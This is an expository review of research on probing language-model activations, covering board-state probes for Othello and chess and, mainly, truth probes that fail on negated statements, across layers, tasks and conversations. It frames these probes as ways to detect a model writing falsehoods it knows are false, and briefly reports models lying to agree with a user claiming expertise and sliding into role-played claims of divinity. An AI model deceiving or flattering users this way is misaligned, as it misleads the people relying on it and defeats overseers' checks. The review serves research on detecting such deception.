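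One chess feature was active when a knight stood on e2 with Black to move, and also when one stood on e7 with White to move. Karvonen and colleagues interpret it as "opponent's knight, one square in front of the opponent's back rank". Karvonen guessed that the network reuses the same computation for both players, which would explain this feature. In chess, unlike in Othello, swapping the players also means turning the board upside down, because white and black pawns move in opposite directions.

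If the whole network worked this way, ownership labels would fail as well. The direction that meant "opponent's knight on e7" on White's turn would mean "opponent's knight on e2" on Black's, so a single probe for e7 could not work for both turns. The labels would also have to give each square's position from the mover's side of the board. One feature, interpreted by eye, is not enough to show whether the whole network works this way. Applying the White-turn probes to Black's turns, once with the board as it is and once with it flipped, would settle the question.

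The same paper contains a negative probing result that still stands. Linear probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of 15 properties of the position, including 0.68 for whether the player has a fork (an attack on two pieces at once) and 0.67 for whether any piece is pinned. The team says this "suggests" that the network does not represent these properties linearly, and that further experiments would be needed to tell whether it represents them at all. This conclusion is more careful than the original Othello one. The choice of target may again be part of the problem, since the label for pins covers both players' pieces anywhere on the board, while the network might track whether one particular piece is pinned. A small network trained on ordinary games also may not compute pins very well.

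### Keeping what the goal needs

Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, argue that probing for the complete state of the world can make language models look worse at tracking it than they are. In their main task, the model reads a description of a row of containers with objects in them and a desired arrangement, then has to write the moves that lead from one to the other.

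They drew on the theory of state abstraction, which classifies simplified descriptions of a state by what they preserve. One description keeps everything needed to predict the effects of any action. A coarser one keeps only what determines how good each action is, and the coarsest keeps only what determines the best action. The team probed for the ingredients of each. Their scores measure how far a probe gets from random guessing (0) to perfect prediction (100). These are the results for Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters:

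| Target | Two examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Which objects each container holds | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| The agent's location | 59.0 | 98.9 |
| Objects within the agent's reach | 54.4 | 95.4 |
| The next object to handle | 32.5 | 83.1 |
| Where that object is, relative to the agent | 46.3 | 92.0 |

Fine-tuning raised the share of tasks Mistral completed from 2% to 92%, but the first row hardly changed. A researcher who probed only for the contents of every container would have concluded that the model had learned almost nothing about the world in these tasks.

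These probes had a hidden layer, so linearity doesn't explain the failure in the first row. The token position they probed matters more. The team read the activation at the point where the model was writing its next action. In a further test on a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, they used the activations at the words naming each object instead, and the score for the containers' contents rose from 7.8 to 95.7. This is not very surprising, because the prompt states where each object is. But attention heads can fetch information from those words when it is needed, so the full state was still available to the model, even though not all of it had been copied to the position where the next action is decided.

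The researchers also changed the goal to see whether the encoding would change too. In the original task, an object's colour was irrelevant, and probes could not recover it. In a new version, the model had to paint some objects. After fine-tuning on it, a probe for whether an object within reach was *not* a given colour scored 37.7, up from 0, while a probe for the objects' colours scored only 1.9. Painting an object is allowed only if the new colour differs from the old one, so the model seems to have encoded colour in roughly the form that the rule uses, though 37.7 is still far from full recovery.

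The team's own results support the claim that the full state cannot be recovered at the position they probed. The results also show that probing the same model at the same position can suggest that it encodes almost nothing about its world or a great deal, depending on what the probe is trained to predict.

### Probabilities over hidden states

Sometimes the input does not determine the state. Suppose a source repeats a pattern of 0, then 1, then a random bit, and an observer who starts at an unknown point sees a 1. It could be the fixed 1 or the random bit, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely, so no network can guess which it is correctly more than two-thirds of the time. A probe for the source's hidden state would have mediocre accuracy even if the network represented all the information the input gives about that state.

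Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, therefore probed for the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. The observer updates them after each token x by Bayes' rule:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Here η is the list of current probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of producing x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

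They trained small four-layer transformers on such sources. For a source with three hidden states, the ideal observer's probabilities form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Linear regression on the final layer's activations reproduced the fractal closely. When they shuffled which probabilities went with which input, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the pattern did not come from the fitting method.

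Another source repeatedly produced two random bits followed by their XOR. Linear regression failed on every individual layer, including the last, but succeeded when the team joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. Their explanation is that many of the 36 possible sets of probabilities lead to the same prediction for the next token, so the last layer can drop the differences between them. The network still kept those differences across its layers. Distances between the true sets of probabilities explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token predictions explained 31%.

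This change of target works differently from the one in Othello. Let s be the hidden state, written as a list with a one in the right place and zeros elsewhere, and let b be the ideal observer's probabilities. Because b is the average of s over everything consistent with the input, the squared error of a linear probe splits into two parts:

E‖s − (Wa + c)‖² = E‖b − (Wa + c)‖² + E‖s − b‖²

The last term does not depend on the probe, so given enough data, regression gives the same weights whether the target is the hidden state or the probabilities. Only the score changes, because the error measured against the probabilities excludes uncertainty that nobody could remove. In Othello, the moves determine the board, so there is no such uncertainty and changing the target would make no difference.

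Shai and colleagues were not trying to reverse an earlier failure, and they report no probes for the hidden states themselves. They cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the XOR source perfectly without encoding the probabilities linearly, so the linear encoding they found in trained networks is a result of training. They did not intervene on the activations, so they did not test whether the networks use these probabilities.

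### Boards with the same legal moves

An ideal predictor has to distinguish any two Othello boards that could lead to different legal moves later, even if both have the same legal moves now. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) saw signs that trained networks do this imperfectly. They studied how a network generalizes when it learns something new, rather than training a probe on its activations.

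They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned an Othello-playing transformer on 100 labelled examples. After repeating this with 100 sets of labels, they checked which other positions the network treated alike. If the network generalizes by board, two move sequences that reach the same board should always get the same answer, and different boards should get unrelated answers. The test depends only on whether two boards are equal, so it gives the same result whether the pieces are described by colour or by ownership.

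On a scale from 0 (no better than an uninformative model) to 1 (perfect), the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network scored 0.63 for telling different boards apart when their legal moves differed, but only 0.46 when their legal moves were the same. The team found the same gap in all five network designs it tried and concluded that the networks tend to group boards by their legal next moves.

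That appears to conflict with the earlier evidence that Othello-GPT encodes the whole board and uses it. But a network can encode every disc and still generalize from whichever features stand out most when it has only 100 examples to learn from. The test positions came only from the first ten moves of games, and boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, which could account for part of the gap.

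Another experiment in the same paper suggests that information about the rest of the board is available to the networks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to predict whether a board had more black or more white discs, which can't be determined from the current legal moves alone. The trained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, while one that started from random weights reached 75.4%. The grouping result therefore shows that a network can contain a variable without relying on it when it learns a new task, not that Othello-GPT lacks a board.

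### Does a coarser state count as the state?

If a network keeps only the legal moves, or only what its current goal requires, then it lacks the full state, and a probe's failure to find the full state is the correct result. Switching to a coarser target would then just make the test easier to pass. This objection doesn't apply to the ownership labels, because the colours can be recovered from them. It does apply to the next object to pick up, which isn't enough to work out the contents of every container.

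The difference matters when the task changes. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit* (2024) warns that a model with an incoherent picture of its domain can fail badly on tasks only slightly different from the one it learned. In an example from physics, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions were almost perfect, then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. When they searched for a formula that matched its answers, they got a different, meaningless law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. A much simpler predictor, given the true masses, positions and velocities, led to Newton's law every time, so the training data did not cause the failure.

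A defender of the transformer could look for another variable that it encodes, such as the shape of each orbit. Finding one might explain how the transformer predicts where the planets go, as Kepler could without knowing about gravity, but it would not show that the transformer encodes Newton's variables.

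## Why do truth probes fail on negated statements?

Language models can write false statements even when they have the correct information, for instance because the prompt tells them to play a liar. A probe that could read from the activations whether a model treats a statement as true would help researchers catch this, since it would not depend on what the model writes. Early truth probes worked well on plain statements, but one kind was wrong more often than right once researchers inserted the word "not". Researchers eventually explained this by keeping truth as the target variable and adding a context variable called polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated.

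### Two early probes

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two ways of building a truth probe. One came from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who had collected 6,084 true and false statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They fed the statements to the language model OPT-6.7b and trained nonlinear probes with three hidden layers to predict from the model's activations whether each statement was true. To check that a probe had not just learned about particular subjects, they trained it on five and tested it on the sixth, where it generally did well.

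The other was contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues (2022) designed to work without labels. It uses pairs of statements that contradict each other, such as "The earth is flat" (x⁺) and "The earth is not flat" (x⁻). The probe f gives each statement a number between 0 and 1, and training minimises the average of

(1 − f(x⁺) − f(x⁻))² + min(f(x⁺), f(x⁻))²

The first term penalises the probe unless its two outputs add up to 1. The second stops it from outputting 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues often reached accuracies above 80%, but only 62.1% on GPT-J. It was the only model they tested that processes text strictly from left to right, as most current language models do.

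### Adding "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers, and added a seventh dataset of 10,000 statements about capitals. They then negated some of the scientific facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The original datasets contained few negated statements.

They trained one set of probes on the six affirmative datasets other than scientific facts. Another set had much more help. Its training data included all seven affirmative datasets, and so the original version of every test statement, as well as 550 negated statements about companies. These are the percentages of statements that the probes classified correctly:

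| Layer | Facts | Negated facts, affirmative training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The results for companies were less extreme. Accuracy was 72% to 77% on the affirmative statements and 43% to 56% on their negations, which rose to 57% to 63% when the training data included negated facts. Bad luck in training probably doesn't explain these results, because Levinstein and Herrmann trained ten probes for each dataset and layer and kept the best.

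They concluded that the original probes were probably "not finding representations of truth" but some other feature that happened to match truth in the training data. This conclusion is about how the probes generalize, and it doesn't settle whether the model encodes truth linearly. The probes that failed were nonlinear, so they were flexible enough to fit a complicated encoding, but their training data included hardly any negated statements.

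Levinstein and Herrmann list several features that a probe could detect instead of truth, including "true and contains no negation". A probe that detected this feature would label every negated statement false and be right about half the time, so it would not produce these results. Nor would a shift in the activations that affected all negated statements equally, because it would push the answers towards all "true" or all "false", which is also right about 50% of the time. To score 37%, a probe has to give false negated statements higher scores than true ones more often than the reverse. Reversing its answers would make it right 63% of the time, so the activations still carried information about truth.

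### Which feature reverses?

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest a feature that would behave this way, which they call "close association". "Beijing" and "China", for example, are closely associated. When a statement gives a city's location, close association usually means that the statement is true if it is affirmative and false if it contains "not".

The probabilities that LLaMA-2-70B gives to statements show a similar reversal. Marks and Tegmark found that they had a correlation of 0.85 with truth for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", but −0.63 for the negated versions. For translations of Spanish words, negation changed the correlation from 0.95 to −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the statement false.

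Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The product τp is +1 if the statement would be true with any "not" removed, and −1 otherwise. "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τp is +1, the same as for "Paris is in France". On affirmative statements τ and τp are identical, so training a probe only on those cannot determine which of the two its labels refer to. Adding a hidden layer doesn't help, because the ambiguity is in the data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing".

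### Truth in two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that language models encode both. Leaving aside everything in an activation x that doesn't depend on truth, their model is

x = τg + τph

Here g is a *general* truth direction, which works the same way for every statement, and h is a *polarity-sensitive* direction, whose sign reverses when the statement is negated. The product τp is an XOR feature, and Sam Marks had already found that such features are readable in language models.

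For affirmative statements p is +1, so x = τ(g + h), and for negated ones x = τ(g − h). Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on affirmative statements by subtracting the average activation of the false ones from that of the true ones. Apart from its length, the result is w = g + h. On a negated statement, the probe's score is

w · x = τ(g + h) · (g − h) = τ(|g|² − |h|²)

The terms that contain both g and h cancel, so g and h need not be at right angles. If g is longer than h, the probe still works on negated statements, but with a smaller margin. If they are equally long, the probe performs at chance. If h is longer, the probe labels true statements false and false statements true.

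For example, let g = (2, 0) and h = (0, 3), so that the affirmative probe has weights (2, 3):

| Statement | Activation | Score from affirmative probe | Score from g alone |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Affirmative, true | (2, 3) | 13 | 4 |
| Affirmative, false | (−2, −3) | −13 | −4 |
| Negated, true | (2, −3) | −5 | 4 |
| Negated, false | (−2, 3) | 5 | −4 |

The affirmative probe gets every negated statement wrong, yet another linear probe, with weights (2, 0), gets all four cases right.

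Real activations contain noise, so accuracies fall between these extremes. If equal random noise in both coordinates reduced the probe's accuracy on affirmative statements to 82%, its accuracy on negated ones would be about 36%. That is close to Levinstein and Herrmann's results, but it doesn't independently support the model, because different lengths would have changed the 36% figure, and Levinstein and Herrmann used nonlinear probes.

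The same example suggests why adding 550 negated statements, only about 3% of the training data, helped so little. If a share q of the statements is negated, with true and false ones equally common in each group, subtracting the averages gives w = g + (1 − 2q)h. At 3%, the score for a true negated statement improves only from −5 to about −4.4. The score becomes positive once negated statements make up more than about 28% of the data, and h drops out when they make up half. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes reached 53% to 60% accuracy, better than this calculation implies, perhaps because their training procedure gave more weight to statements the probe got wrong.

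On this account, Levinstein and Herrmann were right that their probes had not isolated truth. The probes had learned something like g + h, a mix of truth and a feature that reverses under negation. But this failure didn't show that the model lacked a usable truth direction, and Levinstein and Herrmann didn't say it did. They treat whether language models have beliefs as an open empirical question.

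### Why contrast-consistent search fails differently

Contrast-consistent search is immune to this problem in one respect, because every pair it uses includes a negated statement. The two statements in a pair have opposite truth values and opposite polarities, so τp is the same for both. A probe that depended only on τp would give both statements the same output, which the training loss would penalise.

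However, a probe can pass this test by detecting only polarity. If it outputs 1 for every affirmative statement and 0 for every negated one, its loss is zero regardless of which statements are true. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. (Accuracy can't fall below 50% because the method doesn't determine which output means "true".) At the last layer, one probe's average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones.

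Burns and colleagues had foreseen this and normalised the activations of each group by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, without success. Their reported results come from a probe with a hidden layer, which may have recognised negated statements from differences that this normalisation leaves in place. They accept that a better normalisation might exist, but argue that logical consistency alone cannot identify truth. For instance, a probe that tracks whether a statement is "true and commonly believed" also passes the consistency test if it gives the contradicting statement the remaining probability.

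### How the two directions change across layers

The relative lengths of g and h also determine the angle between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements. The two directions are opposite if g is negligible, perpendicular if g and h are equally long, and the same if h is negligible.

Marks and Tegmark had already seen all three arrangements in a single model. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions became perpendicular and eventually lined up. In Bürger and colleagues' model, this means the early layers mainly encode whether the city and the country belong together, and the later ones whether the whole statement is true. This is a sensible order for computing the truth of a negated statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions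 in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar shift.

Model size seems to matter too. Marks and Tegmark compared statements like "x is larger than y" with statements like "x is smaller than y". True and false statements of the two forms separated along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter one. These statements don't contain "not", so polarity is probably only one of several context variables that can reverse a truth probe.

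It is odd, then, that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes inverted in the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, where g should have dominated. Neither their study nor Marks and Tegmark's establishes why. Levinstein and Herrmann read the activation at the last word and Marks and Tegmark read it at the full stop, but Levinstein and Herrmann found little difference between the two positions in early tests. Their scientific facts were more varied than statements about cities, which may have made the general direction weaker. The last few layers also prepare the next-token prediction, and may keep less information about the statement as a whole.

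### Training a probe that allows for polarity

Bürger and colleagues turned their model into a method called Training of Truth and Polarity Direction, or TTPD. It needs simple statements with labels for both truth and polarity, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" (true, affirmative) and "Galileo Galilei did not live in Italy" (false, negated). Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, set out the steps:

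1. Subtract the average activation from every activation.
2. Use least squares to find the g and h for which τg + τph comes closest to the activations.
3. Train a separate linear probe to tell affirmative statements from negated ones, which gives a polarity direction r.
4. Reduce each activation x to two numbers, x · g and x · r.
5. Train a logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for yes-or-no answers, on those two numbers.

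The method includes h in the least-squares fit to keep its effect out of the estimate of g, then discards h. Including h matters most when the training data contain more statements of one polarity than the other. With equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, the fitted g is proportional to the sum of the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements.

The final step can use the polarity direction r to adjust the threshold, since negated statements might have higher or lower values of x · g on average, whether or not they are true. It can't reverse the sign of the truth score for negated statements, because that would require multiplying x · g by x · r. The finished classifier is therefore an ordinary linear probe, with weights made up of g and r. It differs from other linear probes in how the researchers choose those weights.

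In the July 2024 version, TTPD classified 94% of simple statements correctly. The team also tested it on 52 scenarios by Pacchiardi and colleagues, which are more realistic in that the language model itself produces a lie after receiving some context. TTPD was 95 ± 2% accurate on these, compared with 79 ± 8% for logistic regression on the full activations and 73 ± 12% for contrast-consistent search.

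The numbers differ between versions. In the published abstract, Bürger and colleagues give 94% for both tasks. In an abstract on the conference website, they give 95% for simple lies (12 points ahead of an earlier method) and 82% for realistic ones (11 points ahead). The advantage over other methods appears in both abstracts that make a comparison, but its size is uncertain, and with 52 scenarios, each one counts for about two percentage points.

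The realistic scenarios are also a poor test of the explanation for the failure on negated statements, because they differ from the training statements in many ways besides polarity. Marks and Tegmark describe another reason ordinary logistic regression may do worse on them. If the truth direction is not perpendicular to the direction of another feature that varies in the training data, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference. This improves its accuracy on similar data but may reduce it on different data. A method that estimates g from averages does not make this adjustment. The advantage of using averages seems to depend on the task, since Kaiser and Enderby found logistic regression substantially more accurate than TTPD on held-out questions resembling their training data.

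### Polarity and the turn in Othello

Polarity does to a truth probe what the turn does to a colour probe. In both cases a second variable with two values reverses a direction, and a probe that has seen only one of those values gives inverted answers on the other. Colour in Othello-GPT fits the same formula, with the general direction missing. If c is a disc's colour and t is the turn, the network encodes the owner, ct, along some direction h:

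x = cth

Because there was no g to find, training on all the moves together couldn't help, so Nanda and colleagues had to change the target from c to ct.

The equivalent change for statements would be to replace τ with τp, which labels each statement by whether it would be true without its "not". This might make a failed truth probe work in the early layers that Marks and Tegmark describe, as the ownership labels did for the board probe. The change isn't needed in layers that have a general truth direction. Bürger and colleagues kept the truth labels and added polarity to their model of how the activations depend on truth.

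The probe's target is unchanged, since a statement counts as true or false exactly as it did for Levinstein and Herrmann. This avoids the main objection to the Othello result, which is that the labelling code does part of the computation. The researchers supply polarity labels during training, but the classifier receives only the activation for a new statement.

Polarity is less clear-cut than whose turn it is in Othello, though. Either Black or White is about to move, but a sentence such as "Hardly any metals are liquid at room temperature" is not clearly affirmative or negated. Bürger and colleagues list as an open problem how to tell reliably from the activations whether a model treats a statement as affirmative, negated or neither.

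### Is the general direction a single feature?

When the team presented the paper on an online forum, a reader asked whether g was an elementary feature of the model or a combination of others. The reader's examples included the XOR of "is true" and "is French", and a feature present only when a statement is true and the token ends a sentence. If g contained features like these, the probe might fail on French text for the same reason earlier probes failed on negations.

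The authors answered that they could not rule this out, because nobody can test every possible change in the data. They pointed out that g worked reasonably well on new topics, new types of statement, the realistic scenarios and other final tokens such as an exclamation mark, although they had learned it from simple statements that covered a few topics and all ended in a full stop. They considered the realistic scenarios a particularly large change, but agreed that they would need many more tests to be highly confident that g is elementary, "if something like that even exists".

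A hidden feature could go undetected in such tests. Suppose the training statements are all in English, and g includes a small component, perpendicular to the rest, that reverses in French. French statements would then get weaker scores with the right sign, so a test that counted only correct answers might show little change. The probe would invert only if that component made up more than half of the squared length of g. Good accuracy in a new setting therefore shows that any component that reverses there is fairly small, but it doesn't show that g has no such component.

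## How far does a truth direction generalize once polarity is modelled?

Bürger and colleagues estimated their general truth direction from short statements, at one layer of each model. Studies from 2025 and 2026 varied the model, layer, task and surrounding text, and found that truth probes still worked under some of these changes but failed under others. Researchers disagree about whether the failures are evidence against a general truth direction or only against the methods used to find it.

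### Layer, model or probe?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation for why their probes failed on negated statements. They attribute the failure to inconsistency in the language model, and argue that a simple probe is good enough if the model represents truth consistently. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations, using eight Llama models and six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols. The probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions.

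"Success" here means an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, so a probe could succeed and still make many mistakes. Bao and colleagues also read each model at a single layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

How well a truth direction generalizes to negated statements depends strongly on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* examines the same problem in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on other statements of that kind. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, it worked on both kinds of statement.

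The inversion on negated statements requires a feature that combines polarity with truth. The researchers attribute it to early probes capturing sentence polarity, but polarity alone would leave a probe at chance on those statements. Their other measurements fit a combined feature. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction h explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction g about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 g explained more than h.

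Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, so the researchers conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage of the computation rather than a universal property. But the formula x = τg + τph also describes the layers before and after, with different lengths for g and h. A probe trained on affirmative statements transfers to negated ones in layers where g is longer than h, and inverts where h is longer.

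This may explain part of Bao and colleagues' ranking. They read activations at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 of its instruction-tuned version, near the point where g and h are equally strong. For Llama-2-13B they used layer 13. Marks and Tegmark had found that the truth directions for cities and negated cities were roughly perpendicular at layer 12 of that model. Near a crossover like this, the formula predicts results close to chance, a little better on some topics and worse on others. The same models might have passed on all six topics if the activations had been read a few layers later.

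The choice of layer can't be the whole explanation, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes inverted in the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b. That model is older than any in Bao and colleagues' series, so limited capability is a reasonable guess. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters and also found more consistent results in the larger ones. But it compared harmful claims with safe ones, so its result is more about polarity than truth.

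A model may still have a general truth direction even when a probe fitted to affirmative statements fails on negated ones. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, wrote each fact in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false) and gave them to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. At layer 14, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated facts.

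By Bao and colleagues' test, this model would count as representing truth inconsistently. The cosine between its two truth directions was −0.415, so h is about 1.6 times as long as g if the two are perpendicular. Vicidomini chose the layer by its performance on affirmative statements, which can't distinguish g from h. This is one layer of one small model, but it shows that transfer can fail even when a general direction exists. To show that weaker models lack the direction, Bao and colleagues would need to train probes on both polarities and find that those fail too.

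### Harder statements and other tasks

Negation is a mild change compared with some others. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* includes statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on two-city versions of these statements scored 0.57 on the five-city ones, while a probe trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. With only two cities, a model can check both without counting. Performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities.

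Results were similar for arithmetic. Probes trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, transferred well to simple statements about cities (0.96 on average at layer 25) but much less well to equations with two or three operations. The researchers did not check whether the model could solve the harder problems. If the model hasn't computed the answer by the full stop, no truth direction could reveal whether the equation is correct.

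*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes trained on one dataset transferred to similar datasets but mostly failed on the rest. The cosine similarity between two probes' weights was usually below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Training on six datasets did not fix transfer to the seventh, and neither did the best linear combination of the six probes or a nonlinear probe with 16 specialised parts. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports lower cosines among three question sets in five models, none above 0.31 and most within 0.17 of zero.

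Azizian and colleagues' probes targeted whether the answer a model had just generated was correct, while Bürger and colleagues' probe targeted whether a statement given to the model was true. A model can represent its own wrong answer as true, so a correctness probe has to detect signs of error or uncertainty instead. Those signs could easily differ between recalling a name and solving a word problem, even in a model with a perfectly general truth direction.

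The low cosines are also weaker evidence than they look. Suppose the activations on task i are τ(g + dᵢ), where dᵢ is specific to the task, perpendicular to g and to every other task's direction, and three times as long as g. The probes for two tasks then have a cosine of only 0.1, although both contain g. A probe that averages n tasks has the weights

g + (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n

so the task-specific part shrinks as n grows. If the noise in every direction has a standard deviation two-thirds the length of g, accuracy on a new task is 68% after training on one task, 83% after six and 91% after 40. Without g it would stay at 50% however many tasks the researcher added.

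The same example shows why a probe's success on all the tasks it was trained on is weak evidence for g. Even without g, the averaged probe works on every one of those tasks, because its weights include a component along each dᵢ. Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, and it did almost as well as seven separate probes. Adding the separate probes' weights together worked about as well. They take this as a sign that the directions are nearly perpendicular.

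Performance on new tasks is more informative. Azizian and colleagues did not find robust transfer with six training datasets, but Liu and colleagues (2024) reported it after training on more than 40. A weak shared direction would produce this pattern, although the two studies used different data.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides are right, because models contain truth directions at every level of generality. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote five kinds of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, which a sum of unrelated directions can't explain.

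They then looked for both types of direction. They trained a probe on all their domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. This gave a series of perpendicular directions that each worked across the domains. After also removing directions shared by only some domains, they could still find directions that worked on a single domain and were close to chance elsewhere.

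Ying and colleagues also found a better way to compare probes. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. A version that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary explained 98%:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Its ability to predict transfer is not very surprising, since a probe will do well on a dataset if its scores agree with those of a probe that is already nearly perfect there.

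The result does show how misleading the ordinary cosine can be. If two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second, the cosine between the weights is −0.8, but the correlation between the probes' scores is 0.998.

### Conversations, roles and expectations

Ying and colleagues' probes did badly on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Training the model as a chat assistant seems to have made this kind of lying harder to detect. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on it before that training and 0.62 afterwards.

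In the other kind, the prompt instructed the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted *true* statements as lies because they went against what the user expected. Let e be +1 in an ordinary prompt and −1 in this one. The target is τe instead of τ, so a probe that classified literal truth perfectly would score 0 on this dataset. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, including this one, so its direction can't represent literal truth alone.

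Context can also reverse a direction within a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and read its activations at the answer, trying both "Yes" and "No" for each question. A linear probe separated factual answers from non-factual ones, but its output reversed after the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a couple of reversed answers.

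This is the polarity problem with a different context variable, and the researchers fixed it the same way, by adding opposite-day prompts to the training data. But the improved probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model's side of the dialogue was about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually included a claim to be a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions about chakras it now scored false answers higher than true ones.

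The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. When the researchers had the model play both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the probe's output switched with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations follow the role the model is playing, and they don't interpret the reversal as a change of belief. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and small in the 4-billion one, so greater capability doesn't always make a truth probe more reliable.

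A possible reason for this sensitivity comes from Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, because the separation helped it predict the next words. If real models learn to separate them for the same reason, their truth direction may partly encode the kind of text they are processing, which a conversation could change.

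A probe can fail on a conversation even when the truth direction hasn't changed. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 statements into short dialogues for two 8-billion-parameter models. Probes trained on plain statements worked well when a dialogue ended with the lie, but poorly when small talk followed it. The researchers always read the activation at the last token, which may hold little information about a lie several sentences earlier.

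The remedy supports this explanation. Transfer improved greatly when every dialogue ended with a fixed request to consider whether it contained a lie. A request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit came from giving all the dialogues the same ending. Probing at the end of the lie itself would show whether the direction had changed at all.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tried to measure such changes directly in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They prompted each model to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage, and subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one. The vectors with and without the passage were almost perpendicular in early layers and closest in direction in the middle layers. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training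 changed the vector's direction more than passages that agreed with it.

However, these angles may not concern truth. The vector is "support minus refute" for a true statement and "refute minus support" for a false one. A statement has the same label with and without the passage, so reversing the label reverses both vectors and leaves the angle unchanged. The angles would therefore be the same if every statement had a random label. They show that context changes how a model represents its choice to support or refute, which is a different variable from truth.

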